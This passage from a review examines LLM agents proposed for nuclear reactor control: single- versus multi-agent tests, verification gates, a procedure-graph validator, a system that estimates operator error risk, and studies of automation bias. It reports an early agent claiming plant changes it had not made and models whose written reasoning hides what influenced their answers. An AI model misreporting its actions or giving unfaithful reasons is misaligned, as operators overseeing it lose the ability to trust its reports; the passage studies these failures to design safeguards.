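A language model also interprets the operator's approval. If an operator answered "fine, but stop at 95%", the router could take it as permission for the whole plan. A button would avoid this. Han and colleagues intend to make the riskier commands unusable without approval, whichever route a plan takes. They also intend to have the agent reread the plant's values after acting. The tested version closed the incident as soon as the worker finished, whether or not the plant had recovered.

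### One agent or three

In KAERI's most extensive test, Cha, Kim and colleagues examined whether dividing the work among several agents helps. Their May 2026 paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, compared two designs, both using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In one, a single agent looked up the procedure, planned and sent commands. In the other, a planner drafted each set of steps, a leader approved or rejected it, and an executor carried it out. The leader was also a language model, so no human approved the steps.

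The task was to trip a healthy reactor by hand and bring it back to full power, in 26 steps with 66 actions. Each design made 100 attempts.

| Average over 100 trials | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 66.12% | 78.46% |
| Time (seconds) | 228 | 220 |
| Text processed (tokens) | 76,830 | 121,540 |
| Cost | $0.21 | $0.33 |
| Searches of the procedures | 61.2 | 12.1 |

The completion rates need explaining. Cha and colleagues define the measure as the percentage of successful scenario completions, but a share of 100 trials has to be a whole number of per cent. They may have counted steps. With 26 steps in each of 100 trials there are 2,600 in total, and 1,719 and 2,040 of them give exactly 66.12% and 78.46%. Counting actions doesn't work, because no share of 6,600 rounds to 78.46%. (About a quarter of all two-decimal percentages are possible shares of 2,600, so both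 could still fit by coincidence.)

If the figures do count steps, far fewer trials were completed than a reader would assume. According to the paper, most of the errors occurred in steps 14 to 26. If every failed trial got through the first 13 steps and stopped at its first error, at most 56 of the 100 trials with three agents and 32 of the 100 with one agent could have reached the end. If the figures instead represent roughly 78 and 66 completed trials, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calculated confidence intervals.

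The times are also odd, because this system apparently reached full power in under four minutes, while Lee, Kim and Yu's system needed about 25 minutes just to reach 8% power on the same simulator. The simulator may have been running faster than real time, or the agents may have sent commands without waiting for the reactor to respond. In the second case, the times would be a poor guide to how quickly an agent could do the job in a plant.

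### Lost limits and endless rejection

The two designs failed in different ways, which is probably the study's most useful finding. The single agent kept everything in one long conversation, and as new text accumulated, it effectively lost limits it had retrieved earlier. One such limit might be on how fast power rises during a restart. Lee, Kim and Yu aimed to keep the rate near or below 0.5 decades a minute, at which power roughly triples every minute, because a much faster rise could shut the reactor down. An agent that reads this limit before it starts withdrawing the control rods, but has lost it twenty commands later, may withdraw them too fast even though each command is valid on its own.

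One possible remedy is to give a reactor agent the limits for each step when it reaches that step, so it wouldn't have to remember them. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a similar approach in engineering software. Its agent, which builds simulation models, starts each step of its plan with a new context containing only what that step needs, then checks the result against the step's stated requirements before going on.

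With three agents, the leader caught faulty plans before they reached the simulator. But sometimes it kept rejecting the planner's revisions until the system hit its limit on attempts and stalled. These stalls made up a substantial part of the remaining failures. *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan) describes a similar pattern in other tasks, where an agent commits to a wrong approach early and tries minor variations of it until it runs out of steps.

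In a restart, a stall causes delay and costs money. After an accident, it would leave a crew waiting for a plan while the core went on producing heat. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes an agent that limits how many attempts each check may reject, then stops and names the check that failed. In a small pilot with ten multi-step factual questions, agents without checks answered none and ran until an outside limit stopped them. One version with checks answered eight and declined the other two. Fixed program rules made eight of the nine corrections in the study, and a language model acting as judge made the other. The pilot used a small model and did not involve reactors, but a clear refusal after a few minutes would be useful in a control room.

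### Are three agents better, or just more text?

The three-agent design processed 58% more text, which may explain some of its advantage. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and several kinds of agent team the same allowance of text for reasoning. Across four models, the single agent matched or beat the teams at every allowance except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

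They also give a theoretical reason. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that one agent in a team passes to another. The messages come from *C*, so they can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

A planner that summarises a procedure for the leader can leave out a limit, but it can't add information that wasn't already in the procedure and readings. This argument, however, assumes that the single agent makes full use of its information. Tran and Kiela predict that teams can catch up when it doesn't, for instance because its context is long or full of irrelevant text. KAERI's single agent seems to have had this problem. The leader's checks may therefore have helped, or the team may only have kept each agent's conversation from growing too long. Testing a single agent that receives the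 current limits at every step and may use as much text as the team would distinguish between these explanations.

### Two gates, and a step that no manual contains

A leader that is itself a language model is a weak safeguard. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System*, add checks that rely partly on ordinary code. They start from the problem that a plan can go out of date. For example, a valve that worked when the planner wrote the plan may have failed by the time the worker tries to open it.

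Each step therefore must pass two gates before execution. The *feasibility gate* checks the current plant state and blocks a step if its equipment is out of service or has lost communication. It also checks the agent's own software, for example whether the document search has loaded. The *safety gate* first applies fixed rules, such as limits on core temperature and rod withdrawal. A language model then assesses whether the whole sequence is risky in ways the rules don't cover. If a step fails, a planner receives the reason and either replaces that step or adds others before it. The revised plan must then go through both gates again.

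Kim and colleagues demonstrate this on three constructed scenarios. In the first, the plan passes every check. In the second, the target equipment doesn't work, so the planner switches to equipment that serves the same purpose. In the third, the equipment works but the plant is unstable, so the planner adds steps to stabilise it first. The paper names no language model and reports no success rates. The scenarios show that the parts connect as designed, but not how often the gates would let a dangerous step through or stop a good one. It also isn't clear whether the operator has to approve the revised plan or just sees it on the screen.

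Fixed outside checks tend to help. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, a November 2026 paper on factory simulation, cites an experiment in which a syntax checker, a compiler and a formal checker raised the success rate of LLM-written control code for industrial machines from 47% to 72%. Such checks get harder as plans grow. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current methods can verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions but not plans of 50 or more, and KAERI's restart has 66. A gate that checks one step at a time avoids part of this problem, but it may miss a danger that arises only from a combination of steps.

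The planner normally bases a replacement step on the plant's manuals. If it finds no relevant passage, the language model writes its own step, which the paper calls "LLM Fallback". This step goes through the same gates, but they offer less protection than usual. The feasibility gate will pass anything the equipment can do. The fixed rules will pass anything their writers didn't think to forbid, and they are most likely to have gaps in situations that no manual covers. The remaining check is the language model in the safety gate. In Vyas and Mercangöz's chemical plant, a second call to the same model let through some actions that led to a shutdown.

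The operator also has no text to compare the step with. The search may find nothing even though the manual has the answer under another vendor's name for the same equipment. The agent would then invent a substitute for a step that exists.

The simplest solution would be to forbid such steps and have the agent state that it found no procedure. But accidents that no plan foresaw are the main reason people give for using language models here, so a ban would remove much of their appeal. A compromise would be to mark an invented step clearly on the screen, show what the agent searched for, and never execute it without a person's explicit approval. Engineers could also run it on a simulator first, with the reservations about imperfect models in the EvoTaskTree section. (NuHF-Claw, the subject of the next section, adds a gate that depends on the operator's estimated risk of error.)

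### An assistant with no way to act

*Toward LLM-Based Operational Support for NPP Transient Scenarios* (Choi, 2026) describes another KAERI project, a "Co-Pilot" that diagnoses a fault and recommends a response. It has no connection to the controls, so the model can't send bad commands that would need to be blocked. A neural network independently diagnoses the fault from the same readings. If the two diagnoses agree, the system goes on to the next stage. Otherwise, it alerts the operator.

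Choi trained four language models on nine abnormal events from a simulator of a larger reactor. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, diagnosed the fault correctly every time and in 93.3% of cases correctly predicted whether the reactor would trip. It scored 91.8% on following procedures and took 11.5 seconds to answer, while the slowest model took 136 seconds. The diagnosis and trip prediction scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the test probably had 15 questions or a small multiple of that.

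The cross-check is more independent than a second call to the same model, because the neural network works differently. Choi's conclusion that the check prevents a wrong diagnosis by the language model from affecting decisions is too strong, because both models might match an accident outside the nine to the same nearest type. Choi lists tests on unfamiliar events as future work.

The choice of small models matters because they can run on local computers without cloud services. Yeom and Yu's *Development and Deployment of AtomicGPT, a nuclear domain specific LLM* discusses facilities whose security rules prohibit connections to such services. Han's group designed its agent to run on local computers but tested it with GPT-4o over the internet. A plant with a closed network couldn't use that version, and the ten-out-of-ten results may not hold for a model it could use.

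### Carnegie Mellon's list of permitted actions

KAERI checks the plan after the model writes it, whereas the prototype that Park and colleagues presented in July 2026 uses a graph of the procedure to limit beforehand which actions the agent may choose. The prototype builds on their earlier BuildLink, which turned the text of a procedure into such a graph. The nodes are steps, conditions such as "has feedwater flow returned?", and pieces of equipment. The links show the order of the steps and what each one involves.

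The graph for the test procedure has 99 nodes and 85 links, and the agent can take 25 kinds of action, such as starting a pump, setting a valve or moving to the next step. The agent uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. At each turn, software gives the model the plant's state, the current part of the graph and the possible actions, and the model returns one action with a reason. Only actions that a validator accepts reach the simulator. Park and colleagues print six decisions from a trial run.

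| Step | Proposed action | Validator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Go to the next step | Accepted |
| 1.2 | Trip the reactor | Rejected: not linked to this step |
| 2.2 | Set the feedwater valve to 1 | Accepted |
| 2.2 | Set the feedwater valve to 1.5 | Rejected: must be between 0 and 1 |
| 2.3 | Choose the branch "false" | Rejected: no such link in the graph |
| 2.3 | Choose the branch "maybe" | Rejected: must be true or false |

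The group chose the four bad actions to test whether the validator would stop them. The run therefore shows that the validator works on these cases, but it does not measure how well Gemini follows a procedure.

The validator doesn't yet check that an action suits the purpose of the step. It accepted a valve setting of 1 at step 2.2 because the action was available and the number was in range. Those two checks would also have allowed 0, which would presumably shut off the feedwater. Park and colleagues plan to compare each action with the step, its conditions and its intent. Intent is hard to put into fixed rules, because procedures often state what to do without stating why.

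Two of the rejections blocked a proposed reactor trip. This kept the agent within its procedure, but a needless trip is usually much less serious than a missed one. A version for real plants might, for example, pass a proposed trip to the operator at once as well as recording it as an error.

The rejected "false" branch may point to a gap in the graph. In the group's slides, the operator checks at step 2.3 of BuildLink's procedure whether feedwater flow has returned, and goes to step 3.1 if it hasn't. If the prototype uses the same step, "false" is the correct answer when flow hasn't returned, and the validator would have blocked it. The group may have left out the link deliberately to create a test case. But the example illustrates their warning that the checks can only be as good as the graph, because a missing link would stop an agent when the crew needed the other branch.

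A log records every proposal, accepted or not, with the time, the procedure step, the action, the validator's decision and the plant's state beforehand. For accepted actions, it also records the state afterwards. In KAERI's early system, the agent reported changes it hadn't made. This log would have exposed that error, because the plant's state would have been the same before and after. It would also let an investigator see whether an agent kept proposing the same forbidden action, even if the run ended well.

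### Why the log doesn't rely on the agent's reasons

Park and colleagues base their analysis on the procedure step, the validator's decision and the change in the plant. The log includes the model's stated reason for each action, but they don't treat that reason as a true account of how the model chose the action.

Experiments with other language models support this caution. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) found that models changed their answers when researchers hinted at a wrong answer or rearranged multiple-choice options, but didn't mention these influences in their written reasoning. The same thing could easily happen in a control room. An operator might type "I think it's generator A", and the agent might agree but cite only the radiation readings in its explanation. A colleague reading the log would then mistake the agent's answer for an independent opinion.

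Some of the evidence is positive. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length before answering gave considerably more faithful accounts than ordinary models, although the comparison tested only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites a study in which models kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

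By that account, a model's stated reasons would be more trustworthy for control-room tasks that need more calculation. Working out when a water tank will run dry takes several calculations, and a model that writes them down probably uses them, whereas picking a valve setting from a short list takes hardly any, so the reason may play no part in the choice. The format can make the reasons even less trustworthy. Park's group lists the reason after the action and its value, and Han's plans use the same order. A language model writes from beginning to end, so if it fills in the fields in that order, it has already chosen the action by the time it writes the reason, unless it has reasoned separately beforehand.

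Researchers could test this with an established method, which is to insert a mistake into the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes. For the feedwater step, they could change "flow is zero" to "flow is normal" and let the agent continue from there. If it still opened the valve, the stated reason probably didn't determine the action. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (Lee, 2025) instead looks inside a small model to find how it stores and uses knowledge about a boiling water reactor.

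Until such methods are ready for larger models, it makes sense to judge agents by what they do. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a test for agents in electrical engineering, records each agent's explanation but doesn't score it, so a fluent explanation can't raise the score of a solution that breaks physical limits. Explanations are still useful for finding errors. If an agent writes that it opened a valve because the flow was zero, but the log shows normal flow at that moment, an engineer can start by investigating that discrepancy.

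## NuHF-Claw: an agent that estimates the operator's risk of error

KAERI and Carnegie Mellon check an agent's plan against the plant and the procedure. NuHF-Claw, which Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University released in April 2026, also estimates how likely the operator is to fail at the next task. This estimate determines how much the software may do without approval. The method comes from *human reliability analysis*, a branch of safety engineering that calculates how likely people are to fail so that analysts can include operators' actions in an event tree alongside pumps and valves.

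### From procedure text to a simulated operator

In a digital control room, operators reach many readings and valves through on-screen menus, so they can lose time or open the wrong page even when they know what to do. NuHF-Claw is designed to address this problem. A neural network identifies the event from 33 plant measurements, and the software then works out where on the screen the operator must go for each step of the matching procedure.

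NuHF-Claw does this with *AutoGraph*, an earlier program from the same group. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) recorded people's clicks in a simulator and used them to build, by hand, a graph of the menus, buttons and readings with their screen positions. In this graph, checking one steam pressure is a path through three menus to the reading. The software can click through the path itself or flag it as a likely place for mistakes. One path in NuHF-Claw's test took 11 consecutive interactions.

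Another part simulates an operator following the path. It uses ACT-R, a model from cognitive psychology that breaks thinking and acting into small timed steps, such as finding a label, recalling a value and moving the mouse. Adding up the step times gives the total time for the task. Researchers normally have to program an ACT-R model by hand for each task, but here an LLM writes the code.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, tested a related model on students and operators who looked up and checked values on a screen. Its predicted times were off by 3.2 seconds on average and had a correlation of 0.66 with the measured times, so they accounted for a little under half of the variation. This is useful for comparing screen designs, but it provides little information about how long a crew will take to realise that a valve is stuck open, which can matter far more in an accident than the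 time spent clicking.

### Two ways to fail

The calculation follows the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), an eight-step method that human analysts normally work through offline. The method separates two ways an operator can fail. *P<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available, even if the operator works at a normal pace without complications. *P<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that the operator has enough time but makes a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating with another team.

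The time needed has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. NuHF-Claw sets the spread σ at 0.28, a figure that *InSight-R* (2025), another project using the NRC method, describes as empirically validated for nuclear operations. With this spread, 95% of attempts finish within about 1.6 times the median. If the time available is a fixed number, then

$$P_t=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t_{\text{available}}-\ln t_{\text{median}}}{0.28}\right),$$

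where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For a median of 10 minutes and 15 minutes available, the fraction is 1.45 and *P<sub>t</sub>* is about 7.4%. The NRC then combines the two probabilities into an overall *human error probability* (HEP):

$$\text{HEP}=1-(1-P_t)(1-P_c)$$

With a *P<sub>c</sub>* of 1%, the result is about 8.3%, because the operator is too slow 7.4% of the time and makes a mistake in 1% of the remaining cases. The table shows variations of this example, all with a median of 10 minutes.

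| Time available | *P<sub>t</sub>* | *P<sub>c</sub>* | Overall HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.7% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 15 minutes | 7.4% | 1% | 8.3% |
| 12.5 minutes | 21% | 1% | 22% |
| 15 minutes | 7.4% | 25% | 31% |

*P<sub>t</sub>* is very sensitive to the time available, which is hard to estimate in an accident. The NRC has funded a study that asked experts how to estimate both the time available and the time required.

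### How a language model supplies *P<sub>c</sub>*

To find *P<sub>c</sub>*, an analyst first judges how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. NRC tables give a base error probability for each combination. Up to 17 further factors, including noise, training, interruptions and time pressure, can then multiply that probability.

NuHF-Claw estimates the operator's risk of error using KRAIL, an LLM-based tool. Xiao, Chen and colleagues tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 96 written cases (*KRAIL*, 2024). The LLM classifies a case, and software looks up the corresponding error rate. This division is sensible because it prevents the LLM from inventing a probability, although the LLM can still choose the wrong category.

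Choosing the wrong category can still change the estimate greatly. In one pair of entries, both based on expert judgement, the probability that an operator dismisses critical information during an emergency procedure is 0.16% if the operator hasn't formed a mistaken idea of the situation and 25% if they have. In the example above, replacing the lower figure with the higher one would raise the overall HEP from 7.5% to 31%. To choose correctly, the software would have to determine whether the operator has misunderstood the plant, which may not be possible from a record of their clicks.

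With five worked examples in its input, KRAIL identified the main influencing factor correctly in 72% to 89% of cases, depending on the type. But Xiao and colleagues counted a case as correct if that factor appeared anywhere in the model's top five answers, and a gate needs a single number. In the version they tested, an expert also reviewed the model's answers before the software looked up the error rate, but the description of KRAIL's role in NuHF-Claw doesn't mention an expert.

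The KRAIL test covered only the three base factors. The other 17 include time pressure and interruptions, which can change from minute to minute in an emergency.

### What the gate does

According to Xiao and colleagues, the gate in NuHF-Claw uses a *Bayesian network* instead of the NRC's formula. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table that gives its probability for every combination of the variables that affect it. The gate's network calculates a single "Action Risk Probability" from *P<sub>t</sub>*, *P<sub>c</sub>*, the operator's predicted workload and confusion, and the severity of the influencing factors.

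If the estimated risk of error is low, the system may help directly with minor navigation, such as opening the right screen. If it is high, the system may only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval. The paper calls the thresholds "predefined" but doesn't report them or the network's probability tables, so readers can't work out what the system would do in a given case. It's also unclear how far direct help can go, since another passage describes the alternative to human confirmation as "autonomous intervention".

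This design has two problems that better estimates wouldn't solve. The first is that human error probability measures how likely a person is to fail at a task, not how likely the agent is to be wrong. If an LLM hallucinates a valve number on a task that operators would find easy, the estimated risk would be low and the gate would apply its weaker restrictions. The procedure graph should catch some of these errors.

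The gate also gives operators the most work when they are least able to do it. An overloaded operator has to read a suggestion and an explanation, then make a decision. Adaptive automation, described in the first section, can instead take over work from an overloaded person. Xiao and colleagues have a good reason to require approval, because a machine that takes control when the crew is struggling could turn a difficult situation into a disaster. But approval isn't much of a safeguard when it comes from someone the system has just classed as likely to make a mistake. It would make more sense to send the request to a less busy colleague, such as the shift technical adviser.

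### The test

Xiao and colleagues used a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese plant design with helium-cooled reactors. Three graduate students carried out shutdown procedures, which included reducing power, adjusting feedwater and control rods in turn to control the steam temperature, checking valves and connecting the shutdown loop. A reward for finishing quickly put the students under pressure, but the shutdown was still a planned one.

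The paper later mentions six participants. It also reports about three hours of data, although three people working for 20 to 40 minutes each would produce two hours at most. The AutoGraph experiment had six students, sessions of the same length and about three hours of data, so both figures may have come from that experiment.

For the busiest reactor operator, NuHF-Claw predicted a workload of 55.83 out of 100, compared with 33.33 and 36.67 for the other two. A formula from Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection*, reproduces all three scores. It averages six questionnaire ratings, with the rating for good performance reversed. For the busiest operator:

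$$\frac{100+10+100+100+(100-95)+20}{6}=55.83$$

The operator gave the maximum rating of 100 for mental demand, time pressure and effort, the three that matter most in a control room. Low physical demand, low frustration and a belief that the work was going well brought the average down to near the middle of the scale. A gate triggered only by average scores above 60 would not have responded. It would be safer to act on the individual ratings.

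In that earlier study, Xiao and colleagues trained a small language model on questionnaires from real operators. Its predictions explained 90% to 96% of the variation in workload for the three reactor operators, but only 38% for the shift supervisor. They attribute the lower figure to a vague description of the supervisor's job. The average error was similar, at about 4.5 points, so the model got the supervisor's general workload right but did not distinguish well between busy and quiet periods. This is a serious weakness if the supervisor has to approve actions. Without the extra training, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly did worse than guessing the average every time.

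No one worked both with and without NuHF-Claw, so the test can't show whether it prevents errors, saves time or reduces workload. The researchers compared the predicted times with the students' mouse movements and the predicted workload with questionnaires. They report that the times agreed closely but don't give a figure. They also don't report any case in which the gate held back an unsafe recommendation, although the abstract lists this as something the experiment demonstrated. AutoGraph completed its tasks faster than the students in its own experiment, but that experiment didn't compare people working with and without help.

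The AutoGraph experiment also provides a rough check on the error estimates. For one reading that students had to look up, Xiao and colleagues predicted a time of 37.1 seconds and an error probability of 0.82%. They had observed two errors on this task, a rate of 33% if each of the six students did it once, as the published task list suggests. If the true rate were 0.82%, two or more errors in six attempts would occur in about one in a thousand experiments. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers chose this task for its errors and the students were racing for a reward, while the NRC's figures assume that people check their work. Still, the gap is a reason to test such estimates against actual errors before a gate depends on them.

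### Decisions that can't wait 150 seconds

KRAIL takes about 100 seconds on average, and up to 150, to estimate the risk of a task. The operator would finish the 37-second lookup before the estimate arrived. A new estimate would also come too late for the immediate actions after a trip, such as tripping the reactor by hand when the rods haven't dropped, or for closing a relief valve that has just stuck open. Waiting also adds risk to slower tasks. If an operator with 15 minutes available waits 150 seconds before starting a 10-minute task, 12.5 minutes remain, and the chance of running out of time nearly triples, from 7.4% to 21%.

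The delay matters less for decisions that the crew can anticipate, such as when to start a long cooldown or switch to another cooling system. The software could also assess the next steps of a procedure while the operator is still on the current one, although the estimates would go out of date if the plant changed. The 150-second figure comes from a 2024 model, and a newer one could well be faster. Xiao and colleagues hope small local models will respond within microseconds, but a second or two would be enough for almost anything a person has to approve.

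### A language model in charge of a language model

NuHF-Claw limits what its LLM-driven agents may do based on a risk estimate that also relies on an LLM. KRAIL uses an LLM, and an LLM also writes the ACT-R code used to calculate *P<sub>t</sub>*. If this code omitted a step from the simulated task, the predicted time would be too short and the estimated risk too low. Both main inputs to the gate could therefore be wrong for related reasons, such as the same misreading of a procedure.

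A simple way to avoid this is to require approval for every action that affects the plant, as KAERI's alarm-driven agent did in its tests, whatever the estimated risk. The agent could then use the estimate to add protection, such as a second person's approval, but never to remove it. People would get more requests for approval and may start agreeing to them automatically. But an error in the estimate would take up some of their attention instead of removing a safeguard.

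### Judging what an operator knows

Operators' understanding of the plant is harder to estimate than their workload. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, modelled operators' *situation awareness*, their grasp of what the plant is doing and what comes next. They used 212 event reports from Chinese plants, along with simulator trials that measured skin conductance and pupil size. A neural network predicted the operators' questionnaire scores with an average error of 13.8%.

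The weakness is that the scores are operators' ratings of their own understanding, and an operator who is confident in a false diagnosis may give a high rating. At Three Mile Island, the crew might well have reported good awareness while the core was losing water, so even a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have given little reason to warn them. It would be better to train such a model on questions with known answers, such as whether a particular valve is open.

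In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents play the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulations passed 43.5% and 52.6% of the checks for historical plausibility. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to correct its mistake, close to the real crew's 138. However, the agents' instructions described how the real people tended to behave, and another agent secretly corrected them if they recovered implausibly early. The simulation also lasted only about 150 minutes, so the close match is weak evidence that an LLM could predict how long a different crew would stay mistaken.

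### Monitoring the staff

Xiao and colleagues filmed the students during the NuHF-Claw test and recorded their screens, mouse movements and clicks. They want to add eye-tracking, pupil measurements and brain activity. In their earlier workload study, members of the same group warned that such measurements aren't always feasible in normal work and may interfere with it.

Operators would also have reason to worry about who sees the estimates. A record that someone had a 20% chance of error one night could affect a promotion or an investigation, even if they made no mistake and the estimate was wrong. Operators who know that software treats hesitation as confusion may also hesitate less, including when they should stop and check. A plant could reduce these problems by deleting individual estimates after each shift and keeping them from managers, though investigators would probably want them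 after an accident.

Some of the benefit doesn't require monitoring operators or estimating their state of mind. The 11-interaction path is awkward for every operator, and engineers can find it from the procedure and the screen layout alone. They could then shorten it before an emergency.

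## How operators act on advice that may be wrong

NuHF-Claw estimates how likely operators are to make mistakes on their own. Software can also lead them into mistakes by giving bad advice or failing to alert them when something needs attention. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly in flight and process-control simulators, and distinguish several problems that can look alike to an observer.

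Suppose a tube breaks in steam generator B while an agent is advising the crew. If the agent names generator A and the operator isolates it, even though the radiation reading for B is on the screen, the operator has made an error of *commission*. If the agent doesn't mention that the storage tank is running low and the operator doesn't notice either, that is an error of *omission*. Both are forms of automation bias. *Complacency* leads to such errors. After months of good advice, the operator has stopped checking it against the instruments, which does no harm until the advice is wrong. An operator who has lost *situation awareness* may close the right valves, as advised, but be unable to tell the supervisor which generator is leaking. An operator who has lost *skill* may know what is wrong but cool the reactor too fast because they haven't practised a manual cooldown for a long time.

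In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the last two problems matter so much. Designers automate a plant because they consider operators unreliable, but still rely on operators for whatever they can't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. An operator who rarely controls the plant loses practice and has no current picture of its state, yet must take over when the job is hardest. People are also poor at watching for rare events. And if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information than a person can, the operator can't easily judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. If an agent diagnosed faults, her argument would apply to understanding the plant as well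 as controlling it.

### Following a computer known to be fallible

In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 students flew a very simple simulated aircraft. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions.

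Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. But on the 88 events where the aid was right, they averaged 83 correct responses, compared with 72 for the other group, and they did slightly better overall.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so too much trust doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

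Professional pilots can also act on false warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

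### Looking without seeing

A German experiment used a task closer to control-room work. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to find and manage faults in a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. One group of 14 worked alone. The other three groups had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The aid also listed the necessary actions for the second of these groups, and carried them out for the third once the student agreed. The researchers warned all three aided groups to check each diagnosis.

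The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the three groups. Only one of the 14 students who worked alone misdiagnosed that fault.

Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to reject the diagnosis. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation after the decision and asked what each student had seen. Of the 11 who had followed a wrong diagnosis, six hadn't finished checking, and four had checked everything but couldn't report it correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the reading had been much lower. The remaining student had noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway.

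When a system relies on human approval, a record of the operator's clicks can show that the right screens were open, but not that the operator took in the readings. Requiring operators to open certain screens before they approve a plan would therefore give less protection than it seems to.

Manzey and colleagues also found a small loss of skill. When the students worked without the aid again, those who had carried out the actions themselves were better than before at keeping the oxygen level in range, while those whose aid had acted for them were slightly worse. Their ability to diagnose faults did not decline. However, they had used the aid for only two hours, and Bainbridge was concerned with effects over years.

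### When advice is badly misleading

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The underlying paper dates from June 2025, according to the *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) from TDAI, the university's data analytics institute. Each participant looked at ten patients' vital signs and test results and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were about an emergency. They sometimes had no AI help and otherwise saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

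Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%. The university doesn't define the scale behind these percentages. The notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that didn't support the prediction. Mike Rayo, who directs the laboratory, said the bar showing the prediction "swept everything else away".

Doctors respond similarly. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review of automation bias for nuclear regulators, cites a randomised study of clinicians in 13 American states. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI's advice came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower, and the difference between the two drops could easily have been chance. If gains and losses simply averaged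 out, such an aid would raise accuracy overall as long as its advice was biased in fewer than about 20% to 28% of cases.

A favourable average result is less reassuring in a control room, where a crew may face one serious accident in a career. That accident is also likely to be unusual, so an aid's error rate on familiar faults may be a poor guide to how reliable its advice will be during the accident.

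### When people ignore good advice

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Politecnico di Torino in Italy, found that people also disregard help. In the study, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first of four equal groups had paper procedures. The second also had alarms ranked by importance, the third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI guidance as well. The AI, which did not include a language model, detected faults early, described their likely consequences and offered a shortened procedure for the situation.

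Moving the procedures from paper to a screen made little difference. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between the second and third groups and found three significant differences, when chance alone would produce one or two. The AI guidance had a clearer effect in the two simpler scenarios, where participants who had it reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms. In the hardest scenario, where many alarms sounded at once, the only significant difference was that participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms. The share of participants who failed didn't differ significantly in any scenario.

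Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that many participants preferred the ordinary on-screen procedure to the AI's guidance. Several didn't immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and others skipped crucial steps in them. Some tried to follow both sources at once, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI. An agent in a nuclear control room would have the same problem, since the crew would always have an emergency procedure open beside it, and even a correct shortcut could seem to contradict that procedure.

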